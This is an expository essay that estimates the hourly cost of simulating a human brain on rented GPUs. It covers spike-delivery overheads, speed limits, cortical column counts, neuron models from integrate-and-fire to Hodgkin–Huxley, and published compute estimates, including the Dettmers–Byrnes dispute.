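Updating neurons only when they receive spikes wouldn't save much computing. A neuron with 7,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an input every 0.14 milliseconds on average, which is almost as often as the simulation's clock ticks. That is a good reason to build hybrid simulators. *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2014) describes one that updates neurons at every time step but changes the strengths of most learning synapses only when spikes occur.

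Event-driven updates also run less efficiently than the operation count suggests. A program that updates every synapse in order can read memory in long, continuous runs, which processors do best. An event-driven program has to follow spikes, which can come from any neuron and go to thousands of scattered targets. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes the resulting memory access as practically random. A companion paper with the same main title (2021) reports that, for simple neurons, delivering spikes slowed simulations more than updating the neurons or sending data between machines, and that the ultimate constraint was the time spent waiting for memory.

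If these delays triple the effective computing load of the synapses, the overall saving falls from 44-fold to 40-fold. If delivering spikes between cards triples that load again, the saving is about 31-fold, or 18-fold at an average rate of 3 Hz. The tripling for delivery between cards is mostly guesswork, so the saving can only be estimated at about 10- to 50-fold.

None of this can lower the price from the column sum, which counts only one operation per synapse per spike and so already includes the full saving. The sum also omits the computation for the neurons themselves. Suppose each of the 15 billion neurons is as simple as possible and needs ten operations per time step. At 10,000 steps a second, that adds 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly three times the work of all the synapses, and raises the price from $16 to $62 an hour. With a time step of one millisecond, the price would be $22. The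 simulation still costs tens of dollars an hour, but only because the simulated neurons are about as simple as spiking neurons can be.

### Could a simulated brain run faster than life?

Because silicon is so much faster than neurons, a simulated brain might think faster than a living one. In a 2011 discussion of fast minds, Cannell imagined a cortex built from memristors, components that store a value and compute with it in the same place. Running at the speed of its circuits, it would think a million times faster than a person and experience a year about every 30 seconds. But he estimated that the brain's long-distance fibres carry around 100 gigabits a second, so the wiring for a million-fold speed-up would have to carry 100 petabits a second. With the best links then available, he thought a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times was more realistic.

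That machine was purpose-built. Rented cards have a much lower speed limit, set more by communication delay than by the amount of data. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulation running N times faster than real time must finish each step, including any exchange of spikes between cards, within 100/N microseconds.

According to a 2026 calculation, a whole brain of the detailed neurons above could run at up to about five times life speed on 20,000 cards, roughly the number needed for its memory. Each card holds 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds per step in half-precision arithmetic (22 at the reference card's ordinary precision). At five times life speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At ten times life speed, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone take.

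Renting more cards would leave fewer neurons on each, but it wouldn't shorten the delays between them. Zenke and Gerstner give a simple formula for the running time T on n processors:

T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

Here α is the total computation, β is the delay for each round of messages, and γ is the time it takes to move the data. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. With 20,000 cards, sharing each step's spikes takes 15 rounds. Senk and colleagues put the delay of a modern link at about half a microsecond, so the rounds take 7.5 microseconds. Adding the 11 microseconds spent computing the neurons gives just over five times the speed of a living brain, in line with the 2026 figure. If computation took no time, the limit would be about 13 times.

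GPUs also lose time because the computer's main processor has to launch each batch of work separately. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum delay of 2.5 microseconds per launch. One widely used simulator needs four launches per step, which limits it to about ten times the speed of real neurons, even on a single card.

These calculations assume that all the cards wait for one another at every step, but a good program can avoid some of that waiting. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so the message needn't arrive at once. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons on a Chinese supercomputer, with an average delay of about 76 steps between a spike and its effect on another processor. Their program sends urgent spikes first and uses the delay to send the rest while computation continues. For the whole brain, it kept 94% of its efficiency when they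 quadrupled the number of machines to 18,432.

When the same 18,432 machines simulated half a brain, efficiency fell to 71%, because each machine had too little computation to do while messages were in transit. Running a brain much faster than real time would cause the same problem.

Processors can also run ahead without waiting, then go back and correct any neuron that receives a late spike. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, tried this on a model of a marmoset brain, which ran at most 1.4 times faster than on the simulator they started from.

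Simulations of small pieces of cortex can already run much faster than real time. Senk and colleagues report a record of 20 times real time for the one-square-millimetre circuit, using 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The BrainScaleS system, which gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, reaches 10,000 times real time, but so far only a scaled-down version of the cortical circuit fits on it. Cannell was right that silicon neurons can be far faster than living ones. But Senk and colleagues report that a model of 32 areas of the macaque visual system still runs much slower than real time on ordinary processors and GPUs.

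Cannell later argued that a brain-sized network on GPUs couldn't run 1,000 times faster than real time in the near future, although the same hardware could run 1,000 copies of it at about real time. The five-fold gain would still lower the price. Twenty thousand reference cards cost $40,000 an hour, so if they simulated five hours of brain activity in that time, each simulated hour would cost $8,000.

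## How many cortical columns are there, and can one program stand for all of them?

Hawkins's figure of 150,000 cortical columns depends on a chosen column size, not a count, because over most of the cortex anatomists can find no edges separating one column from the next. The choice of size doesn't affect the cost of $16 an hour, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to write one small program for a column and run a copy for each.

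### From a cat's cortex to 150,000 columns

The idea of the cortical column came from electrical recordings made in the 1950s, when the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went in at a right angle to the surface, successive cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as a bent hair or a rotated joint, on nearly the same patch of the body (Haueis, 2016, *The life of the cortical column*). When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually along the path. Mountcastle inferred that cells with the same response form vertical columns, at most half a millimetre wide.

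Mountcastle's co-workers were so sceptical that they asked not to appear as authors. He and the anatomist Tom Powell later repeated the work in monkeys and found that the type of response changed about every half millimetre, although the tissue showed no border at those points.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex, where cells in a vertical line respond most strongly to edges tilted at the same angle. These groups of cells are shaped more like winding slabs than pillars, but they are still called columns. By the late 1970s Mountcastle had extended the idea into a general theory of the neocortex, in which every column performs the same computation and only the inputs differ.

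Hawkins adopted this theory and added an account of what the computation is. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017), his group proposed that a single column of sensory cortex can learn complete objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it senses it. A column with input from one fingertip would learn how a coffee cup feels at each place the finger might touch. If several fingers touched the cup at once, their columns could compare which objects fit their inputs and recognise the cup sooner.

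If Hawkins is right, a column is a small but complete learning machine, and it makes sense to estimate the cost of simulating one and multiply by the number of columns. The paper models columns with sharp borders, which are clearest in the part of a rat's cortex that serves its whiskers. But it acknowledges that the exact anatomy is unsettled and that the cortex is more generally continuous.

### The same cortex, cut up differently

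Other writers give very different counts. Cannell put roughly 20 billion cortical neurons in perhaps a million columns. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and writes about brain-like AI, describes a column as 100 minicolumns of 100 neurons each, which would give the neocortex 1.6 million columns. Elsewhere he puts hundreds of thousands of columns in the primary visual cortex alone, more than Hawkins gives for the entire cortex.

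They don't disagree about how much cortex there is. The table below uses 16 billion neurons and 150,000 square millimetres, except in Cannell's row, which keeps his figure of 20 billion neurons. The table's last column multiplies each count by the price of one of Hawkins's columns, a little over a hundredth of a cent an hour.

| Unit | Neurons in each | Number in the neocortex | Price per hour at a fixed price per unit |
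|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's column, 1 mm² | 107,000 | 150,000 | $16 |
| Mountcastle's widest column, 0.5 mm across | 21,000 | 760,000 | $81 |
| Cannell's column | 20,000 | 1 million | $107 |
| Byrnes's column | 10,000 | 1.6 million | $171 |
| Minicolumn | 100 | 160 million | about $17,000 |

Only the first price is right. The others apply the price of simulating 107,000 neurons to a much smaller block. This error can occur when an estimate starts from the cost of a column, especially if the cost comes from one author and the number of columns from another. Starting from the total number of neurons avoids it. An easy check is to multiply the number of columns by the neurons in each. If a program stands for 100,000 neurons, running a million copies means paying for 100 billion neurons, six times as many as the neocortex has.

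### Is it the same circuit everywhere?

There is decent evidence that the cortex is built from similar parts. *Columnar connectome* cites a large literature, mostly on the visual cortex of monkeys and other primates, that supports the existence of functional units less than a millimetre across with tens of thousands of neurons each. The neurons in a unit differ but share a preference, so a single stimulus can activate most of them together, and researchers can see this with electrodes, optical imaging and high-resolution brain scans. Anatomists who counted cells through the full thickness of the cortex in 1980 got similar numbers in different areas and in brains of very different sizes, except in the primary visual cortex of primates. People who are blind from birth use their visual cortex for other things, which suggests that the tissue can do more than vision.

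None of this identifies the computation the parts are supposed to share. The idea of a repeated circuit goes back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Douglas and Martin (2007) wrote that finding it had "proved elusive", though partial drafts of it exist. Similar cell counts are also weak evidence of similar function, because two chips with the same number of transistors can do quite different jobs.

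The best-known attack on the column came from the vision scientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who reviewed fifty years of research in 2005 and reached what they called "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Much of their case came from comparing species. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, repeat several of the examples:

- Rats and squirrels have neurons that respond strongly to edges at a particular angle, but these neurons don't form columns.
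- Cats, beavers and raccoons have whiskers but lack barrels, the distinct blocks of cells that serve single whiskers in a rat. Guinea pigs have barrels but don't sweep their whiskers to feel their way around.
- About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers have examined lack the columns that separate input from the left and right eyes. In others, only part of the visual cortex has them, and these monkeys see normally.

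Squirrel monkeys are the hardest example to explain away, because some have no eye-specific columns and others have them only in places. Such columns can hardly be essential to how the species sees. But they are only one kind of column, and a monkey without them may still have the same local wiring between its cells. The example is therefore stronger evidence against columns as visible blocks than against a repeated circuit.

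Haueis and Margulies think the column has failed as a building block of the cortex, because its problems have persisted through seven decades of better methods. The borders between columns are missing, many areas don't respond in columns at all, and the columns that do exist vary between species and individuals. They say neuroscientists could either give up looking for a common block and describe each area on its own, as Horton and Adams wanted, or replace the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neurons that da Costa and Martin have advocated. In this pattern, signals from the thalamus enter the middle layer of the cortex, pass to the upper layers, circulate between those and a deep layer, and then go on to the deepest layer and out of the cortex. The wiring diagram comes from the visual cortex of cats, and neuroscientists don't yet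 know whether all mammals share it.

The canonical microcircuit has no fixed width, so it avoids the problem of missing borders. But without a fixed width it also has no definite count, so nobody can estimate the total cost by pricing one copy and multiplying by 150,000.

Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, object on different grounds. They describe a gradual change across the whole cortex, from areas with six distinct layers, most clearly the primary visual cortex, to evolutionarily older areas where the fourth layer is faint or missing. The connections change too. Signals from an area with more elaborate layers to one with simpler layers arrive in small, column-like patches, while signals in the other direction spread in broad bands across many columns, mostly through the top layers. A program for a column of visual cortex would therefore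 lack some of the inputs that a column near the front of the temporal lobe receives, and would have an extra layer.

The anatomists' objections matter for whether anyone could write the software, but they have only a small effect on what it would cost to run. Barbas and colleagues also argue that the variation follows simple rules, so one program with a few adjustable settings might cover most of it. If engineers had to write a separate program for every area, the job would take them much longer, but the hourly rent would stay about the same as long as the programs were of similar size.

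Columns that run the same program still need separate memories, because two columns with identical learning rules will store different things once they have had different inputs. Byrnes mentions one exception, in the primary visual cortex. Each patch there presumably has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an artificial vision network learns one edge detector and applies it across the whole image. A programmer could therefore replace many of these columns with a single set of numbers. But Byrnes has no comparably simple account for most of the rest of the cortex.

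### Doing a column's job without its cells

The case for a low price is much stronger if the program does not have to imitate neurons. Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, in a few steps, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. Both methods give the right answer, but the second is slower by orders of magnitude. On this view, simulating a column's neurons is like simulating the calculator, and someone who understood what the column does could write a program that skips most of the computation.

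A later addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful programs ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers. Judging by clock speed alone, giving up perfect accuracy cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 120.

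Those less demanding programs often needed special corrections for particular games. Programmers could write these because they knew what each game was supposed to do, but nobody knows what a column is supposed to do. Cannell met a related objection when he compared the brain to a circuit that engineers could rebuild more efficiently. Engineers design circuits so that most of the physics can be ignored, since otherwise they couldn't get them to work. Neurons evolved without that constraint, so the details that matter in them may not separate neatly from those that don't. I find no decisive reply in the discussion, but artificial networks that recognise speech or images show that at least some of the brain's abilities can be reproduced without its cells.

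### Byrnes's gaming computer

This argument underlies the estimate mentioned earlier, in which Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level AI. He put the chance at 85% for a gaming computer on sale in 2033, if the AI were allowed to run at a fifth of human speed. He used "human-level" to mean able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both estimates are for functional equivalence only.

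To estimate the arithmetic needed, Byrnes starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second across the whole brain and allows one operation for each. The top of that range is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the gaming card he had in mind supplies 8.3 × 10¹³. He then argues that a sensible program should need perhaps 100 times less arithmetic than a simulation of neurons, though he says he gives this factor "without justification". He treats the factor as a safety margin and keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit. Meeting that limit takes two reference cards, at $4 an hour.

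Many forecasters expected far higher requirements. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate among 108 of them on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. That would cost about $9,000 an hour on reference cards.

The more surprising part of the estimate concerns memory. Byrnes thinks an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information, and gets there as follows:

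- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably compress to about 100 GB.
- It holds perhaps 100 times as much as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, which leaves about 1 GB for a person.
- The parts of the cortex that store this kind of knowledge make up roughly a tenth of it, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB.

As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which Byrnes thinks is if anything too much. That is about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He suggests that the brain is very redundant, and that one working connection may take a group of ten neighbouring synapses, repeated in each of ten neighbouring minicolumns. In a later correction he considered 100 GB instead, and thought it made little difference to his conclusion.

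Each step is a rough guess. The second is especially hard to check because it compares a model's knowledge of facts with a person's, then assumes that the other nine tenths of the cortex are about as dense. Cannell's main objection was that a circuit may need far more memory to run quickly than to store its contents in compressed form.

### A hundred thousand numbers per column

A researcher in another online discussion made the idea more concrete. He suggested replacing each column with a small neural network of 10,000 or perhaps 100,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and guessed that this would keep 80–90% of the column's effective capacity. With Hawkins's columns and two bytes per parameter, the memory needed is

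150,000 columns × 100,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 30 GB

This fits on one reference card, which rents for $2 an hour. The card could read all the parameters 100 times a second. Doing one multiplication and one addition per parameter on each reading would use less than 5% of the card's arithmetic capacity.

But a column of this size has about 100,000 neurons and 700 million synapses, so the network would have one parameter for each neuron, or one for every 7,000 synapses. Byrnes's groups of synapses would account for a factor of 100 in that ratio. 30 GB is still enough to hold what the cortex stores if he is right that it stores only 10 GB, but not if it stores 100 GB.

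The researcher may also have meant a much smaller unit, since he mentioned microcolumns, another name for minicolumns, just before he suggested the networks. The cortex has about 160 million minicolumns. Giving each one a network of 10,000 to 100,000 parameters would take 3.2 to 32 TB, or 40 to 400 reference cards, at $80 to $800 an hour. Each parameter would then replace only 7 to 70 synapses, which is much easier to believe, but simulating the cortex would no longer be cheap. The price could therefore be as low as $2 an hour or as high as $800, depending on what he meant by "column".

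For the $2 version to work, a small network would have to reproduce how a column responds to its inputs, including new ones. Someone would have to train the network, either on recordings of everything that enters and leaves a column, which nobody has, or with a learning rule good enough for the simulated columns to learn from scratch. The networks would also have to keep learning while they ran.

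The simulated columns would also have to exchange signals, and the 30 GB doesn't cover that. The researcher called the rules for connecting columns the tricky part. Haueis and Margulies report that 90% of the synapses in one set of reconstructions from cat visual cortex were with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. Most of what a minicolumn does therefore involves cells outside it, so it would be strange to replace one on its own. A wider column contains more of its own connections, but many cortical neurons have branches that run two or three millimetres sideways, past the edge of a one-millimetre block.

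Nobody has shown that a network of this size can replace a column, let alone that 150,000 such networks together would think. The nearest thing to a test is the prototype from ETH Zurich, whose learning modules follow Hawkins's theory. Its human-scale version would need about 3 GB per module, 15,000 times the small network's 200 KB. The 200 KB is a guess, whereas someone has run the prototype, though it may well use more memory than it needs.

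Even a perfect generic column would be of little use for emulating a particular person, because its parameters would have to match what that person's columns had learned.

### The parts without columns

A count of columns covers only the neocortex, so it leaves out the cerebellum and its roughly 70 billion neurons.

The cost of adding the cerebellum depends on whether one counts only its synapses or also the updates to its neurons. Even with a generous average of 100 synapses per neuron and five spikes a second, the synapses would take 35 trillion FLOP/s, about half a reference card. Updating every neuron 10,000 times a second, at ten operations an update, would take another 105 cards and cost $210 an hour. Updating them 1,000 times a second instead would take 11 cards and cost $22 an hour, which is still more than the original price of the whole cortex.

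Whether to pay for simulating the cerebellum depends on the goal. Byrnes regards the cerebellum as a huge workaround for slow nerve signals. Fast chips wouldn't have that problem, so a designer who only wanted the brain's abilities might leave the cerebellum out. Doctors have described a few people born without one who could walk and talk, though usually late and with difficulty. An emulation would need the cerebellum, because it would reproduce the slow signals, and its cortex would have spent a lifetime relying on the cerebellum to make up for them.

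The other missing regions, which are the thalamus, the brainstem and the rest of the structures beneath the cortex, have only around a billion neurons between them, so they would add about a dollar an hour at the rates used for the columns. But they are much harder to leave out, because nearly all sensory information except smell reaches the cortex through the thalamus, and the brainstem keeps the cortex awake. Damage to a small part of the brainstem can put a person in a coma. A simulated cortex with no substitute for these inputs would probably do nothing interesting, however accurate its columns were.

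The hippocampus lies at the inner edge of the cortex and has a simpler layered structure. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but for the rest of his life he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. An AI could store some of these memories in an ordinary database, and many already do. An emulated person would need a simulation of the hippocampus itself. We couldn't use the uniform-cortex hypothesis to write a program for the hippocampus, thalamus or brainstem, because none of them consists of repeated neocortical columns.

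## How much detail inside each neuron has to be computed?

The $16 estimate treats a neuron as little more than a running total of its inputs that triggers a spike when it gets high enough. Real neurons also have branches that produce their own electrical spikes, many kinds of ion channel, and about 10 billion protein molecules each. If human abilities depend on much of this detail, simulating a brain will cost far more than tens of dollars an hour. Otherwise, most of the computation in a detailed simulation is unnecessary.

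The amount of computation required is by far the most uncertain input to the price. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. On reference cards, that would cost between $30 and $30 quadrillion an hour. One hour at the top figure would cost more than two hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

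### Neurons without a shape

The cheapest option is a point neuron, which has one voltage and no internal shape. In the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage, V, leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time, or 4,000 to 40,000 a second. The model captures when a neuron would fire if all its inputs arrived in the same place. It leaves out ion channels and can't produce rapid bursts of spikes or a threshold that shifts with recent activity.

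A model by Eugene Izhikevich adds a second variable, u, for the cell's recovery from recent activity:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

After each spike, the program resets v to c and adds d to u. By adjusting a, b, c and d, a modeller can get regular firing, bursts and several other patterns that real neurons show. Running the model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps, but can take hundreds or thousands when accuracy matters. The model's behaviour can also change with the length of the time step, which is a problem because the brain has no time step.

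### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a spike arises from the movement of ions, using experiments on the giant axon (output fibre) of the squid. Their main equation is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The last three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a leak that is always open. Each g is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops.

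The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1, and give the fraction of each type of gate that is open. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open together, hence m³h. A potassium channel needs four n gates. Each variable has its own equation, of the form

dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V)m

Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage.

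These equations produce a spike without a rule that sets a threshold. An incoming current raises the voltage, which opens the m gates within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more m gates. About a millisecond later, the slower h gates have shut the sodium channels and the n gates have opened, so potassium flows out and the voltage falls. The h gates take time to reopen, so the neuron can't fire again immediately.

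The model captures the shape of spikes as well as their timing. Its terms correspond to physical quantities, so a researcher can lower the potassium conductance, g_K, to simulate a drug that blocks potassium channels. Simulating one millisecond takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations, because each step involves four linked equations with several exponentials. But the model still uses a single voltage for the whole cell.

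### Adding the branches

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, branching fibres in which the voltage can differ a good deal from place to place. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments and gives each one its own voltage and channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in voltage, so segment j in an unbranched stretch gains the terms

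g(V_{j−1} − V_j) + g(V_{j+1} − V_j)

A model that divides a neuron into segments can reproduce a spike that starts in one branch and dies out before it reaches the cell body. Detailed versions have hundreds or thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five are often enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

The table shows the cost of simulating all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, excluding their synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley row is based on an assumed 1,000 operations per millisecond, and the last row is based on the assumption that cost grows in proportion to the number of segments.

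| Neuron model | What it adds | FLOP/s per neuron | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Spike times | 4,000–40,000 | $10–$103 |
| Izhikevich, coarse steps | Bursts and other firing patterns | 10,000–40,000 | $26–$103 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one segment | Ion channels, spike shape | 1 million | $2,600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 segments | Basic effects of dendrites | 3.45 million | $8,900 |
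| Hodgkin–Huxley, 500 segments | Separate events in fine branches | 345 million | $890,000 |

Tens of dollars an hour is therefore enough to simulate only point neurons. Adding realistic ion channels to each cell raises the price to thousands of dollars an hour, not including the cost of simulating synapses.

### What a synapse does besides add

The column sum treats a synapse as a fixed number to add. In a real synapse, the current rises and fades over several milliseconds, and modellers usually describe it with a standard curve called an alpha function.

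Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, a synapse has a store of resources, and each spike uses up a fraction of what is left. If the fraction is a half, the second of two spikes in quick succession has half the effect of the first. The store then refills over about a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues build two reference models from these parts. The simple one combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with alpha-function synapses, and the more detailed one combines five-segment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with Tsodyks–Markram synapses. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 essay with rough calculations by the AI model Claude, uses the report's data on how much compute each part needs. It estimates that the detailed model would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain, 98% of it for synapses. The report's web summary,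 *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives about 10¹⁹. Running the detailed model on reference cards would cost about $420,000 an hour.

The simple model can cost far less to run than its 170 trillion synapses suggest. Alpha-function currents with the same time course add together, so a program can keep one running total per neuron instead of one per synapse. If each neuron needs 14 operations every tenth of a millisecond, each arriving spike needs one addition, and neurons fire once a second on average, simulating the whole brain costs about $360 an hour.

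That makes the detailed model more than a thousand times as expensive, mostly because the program updates every synapse at every tick. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the price 45-fold, to about $9,400, as calculated earlier. The remaining difference, about 26-fold, comes from the extra biology.

### Down to the molecules

A synapse is also a chemical system, and researchers can simulate it by tracking individual molecules as they drift and react. The 2026 essay describes one such simulation of a single dendritic spine, the small bump on a dendrite where a synapse usually sits. The simulation followed about 1,000 molecules and took about ten days on one machine to cover ten seconds of biological time, which is about 86,400 times slower than real time. Simulating all 170 trillion synapses this way in real time would take about 15 quintillion machines.

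Molecular dynamics goes further and simulates individual atoms. It can show how an ion passes through a channel, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that runs usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and only a few microseconds on the best hardware. Channels open and close over milliseconds or longer. Nobody can simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to observe its activity. According to the report, such simulations are likely to supply measurements for simpler models instead.

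### The published totals in dollars

Grace priced the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The table below recalculates the prices for reference cards.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain, so their figures can differ from his without either set being wrong.

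| Estimate | FLOP/s | Arithmetic per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of range | 10¹³ | $0.30 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | $30 |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10¹⁷ | $3,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $30,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed model | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | $420,000 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | $30 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10²² | $300 million |
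| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | $300 billion |

Even within Carlsmith's plausible range, the price varies 10,000-fold. "Tens of dollars an hour" is a reasonable middle guess, but the price could also be $3,000 an hour.

### Dettmers's case for a far higher figure

Dettmers thinks the usual estimates leave out most of what a neuron does, and his main example is the dendritic spike. When enough charge builds up in one of the neuron's branches, that branch can fire on its own. The spike opens channels in neighbouring branches and amplifies their signals, whether or not the cell body fires. Dettmers compares the effect to max-pooling, a step in image-recognition networks that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch.

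His estimate for the brain is

86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Dettmers multiplies the number of neurons by the times per second that each one fires, then by 10,000 synapses over five time steps, and then by five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again over five time steps. Doing this arithmetic on reference cards would cost about $32 million an hour. Dettmers calls his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out signals that travel back into the dendrites, processing inside spines, direct electrical connections between cells, and changes in proteins and genes.

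Steven Byrnes replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches when it should add them. Most synapses are nowhere near most branches, so a sensible program would combine the inputs on each branch and pass the result towards the cell body. The formula also pairs every recent moment at the synapse with every recent moment in the branch, which raises the estimate by a factor of 25. A simulation would normally store the neuron's current state and update it instead. At any given moment, most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation needed by about another factor of ten. Byrnes's total was roughly 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

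Dettmers's own figures for Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum, show how much the multiplication matters. He assumes the brain has 100 million of them, each with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and ten branches per dendrite. Multiplying synapses by branches, with five time steps for each, gives 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is nearly half his total, from about 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Adding them instead gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 45,000 times less.

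I think Byrnes is clearly right about the formula. Dividing Dettmers's figure by 50,000 would give about $640 an hour, but Byrnes warned against treating that as his own estimate. He had shown that one calculation gave too high a figure, and the true cost could still be large for other reasons. Real neurons produce dendritic spikes, which a point neuron model can't.

### Seven layers to imitate one neuron

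A later experiment supports Dettmers's view of neurons more directly. It measured how many layers of the units used in today's AI networks are needed to do what one cortical neuron does. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) traces these units to the perceptron, a 1950s model of the neuron that sums its inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random patterns of synaptic input into a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex and recorded the model's voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated cell would fire.

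Networks without a structure for handling time failed, even when they were deep and wide. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded by applying filters across time. Its AUC was 0.9911, which means it scored a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one 99.1% of the time. It also explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage.

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needs five to eight layers. It also reports that the network worked well on inputs very different from its training data, so the network had done more than memorize examples.

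Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Magnesium ions block these receptors until the local voltage rises, so a synapse has more effect when its neighbours are active too. A common formula for the unblocked fraction, at a typical magnesium concentration of 1 millimole per litre, is

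B(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.062V) / 3.57)

with V in millivolts. At −70 mV, near the resting voltage, only about 4% of the receptors' conductance is available. At −20 mV it is about 51%. A cluster of active synapses can therefore set off a strong local response that the same number of scattered synapses would not.

In the seven-layer network, the connections between layers take 6 × 128 × 128 multiplications, and as many additions, to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. Doing this for the 16 billion neurons of the neocortex would cost about $94,000 an hour. That assumes each filter covers only one millisecond, and filters ten milliseconds long would cost ten times as much.

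But the size of the network is a poor guide to how much computing the neuron needs, because imitating even a simple neuron can take far more arithmetic than simulating it directly. To test their method, the same researchers trained a network to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. One hidden unit was enough, but it used the last 80 milliseconds of input from each synapse, so it had to apply 8,000 weights every millisecond. Simulating the neuron directly takes 4 to 40 operations, plus an addition for each arriving spike.

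Simulating the NMDA receptors directly also takes little computation. All the receptors in one segment of a dendrite are at the same voltage, so a program can add up their conductances and calculate B(V) once. An artificial network needs several extra layers to learn this effect, but a model that already has the right equation can compute it in a few dozen operations per segment. The study by Beniaguev and colleagues is good evidence that a point neuron is a poor copy of a pyramidal cell, but much weaker evidence that a good copy has to take a lot of computation. They report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated.

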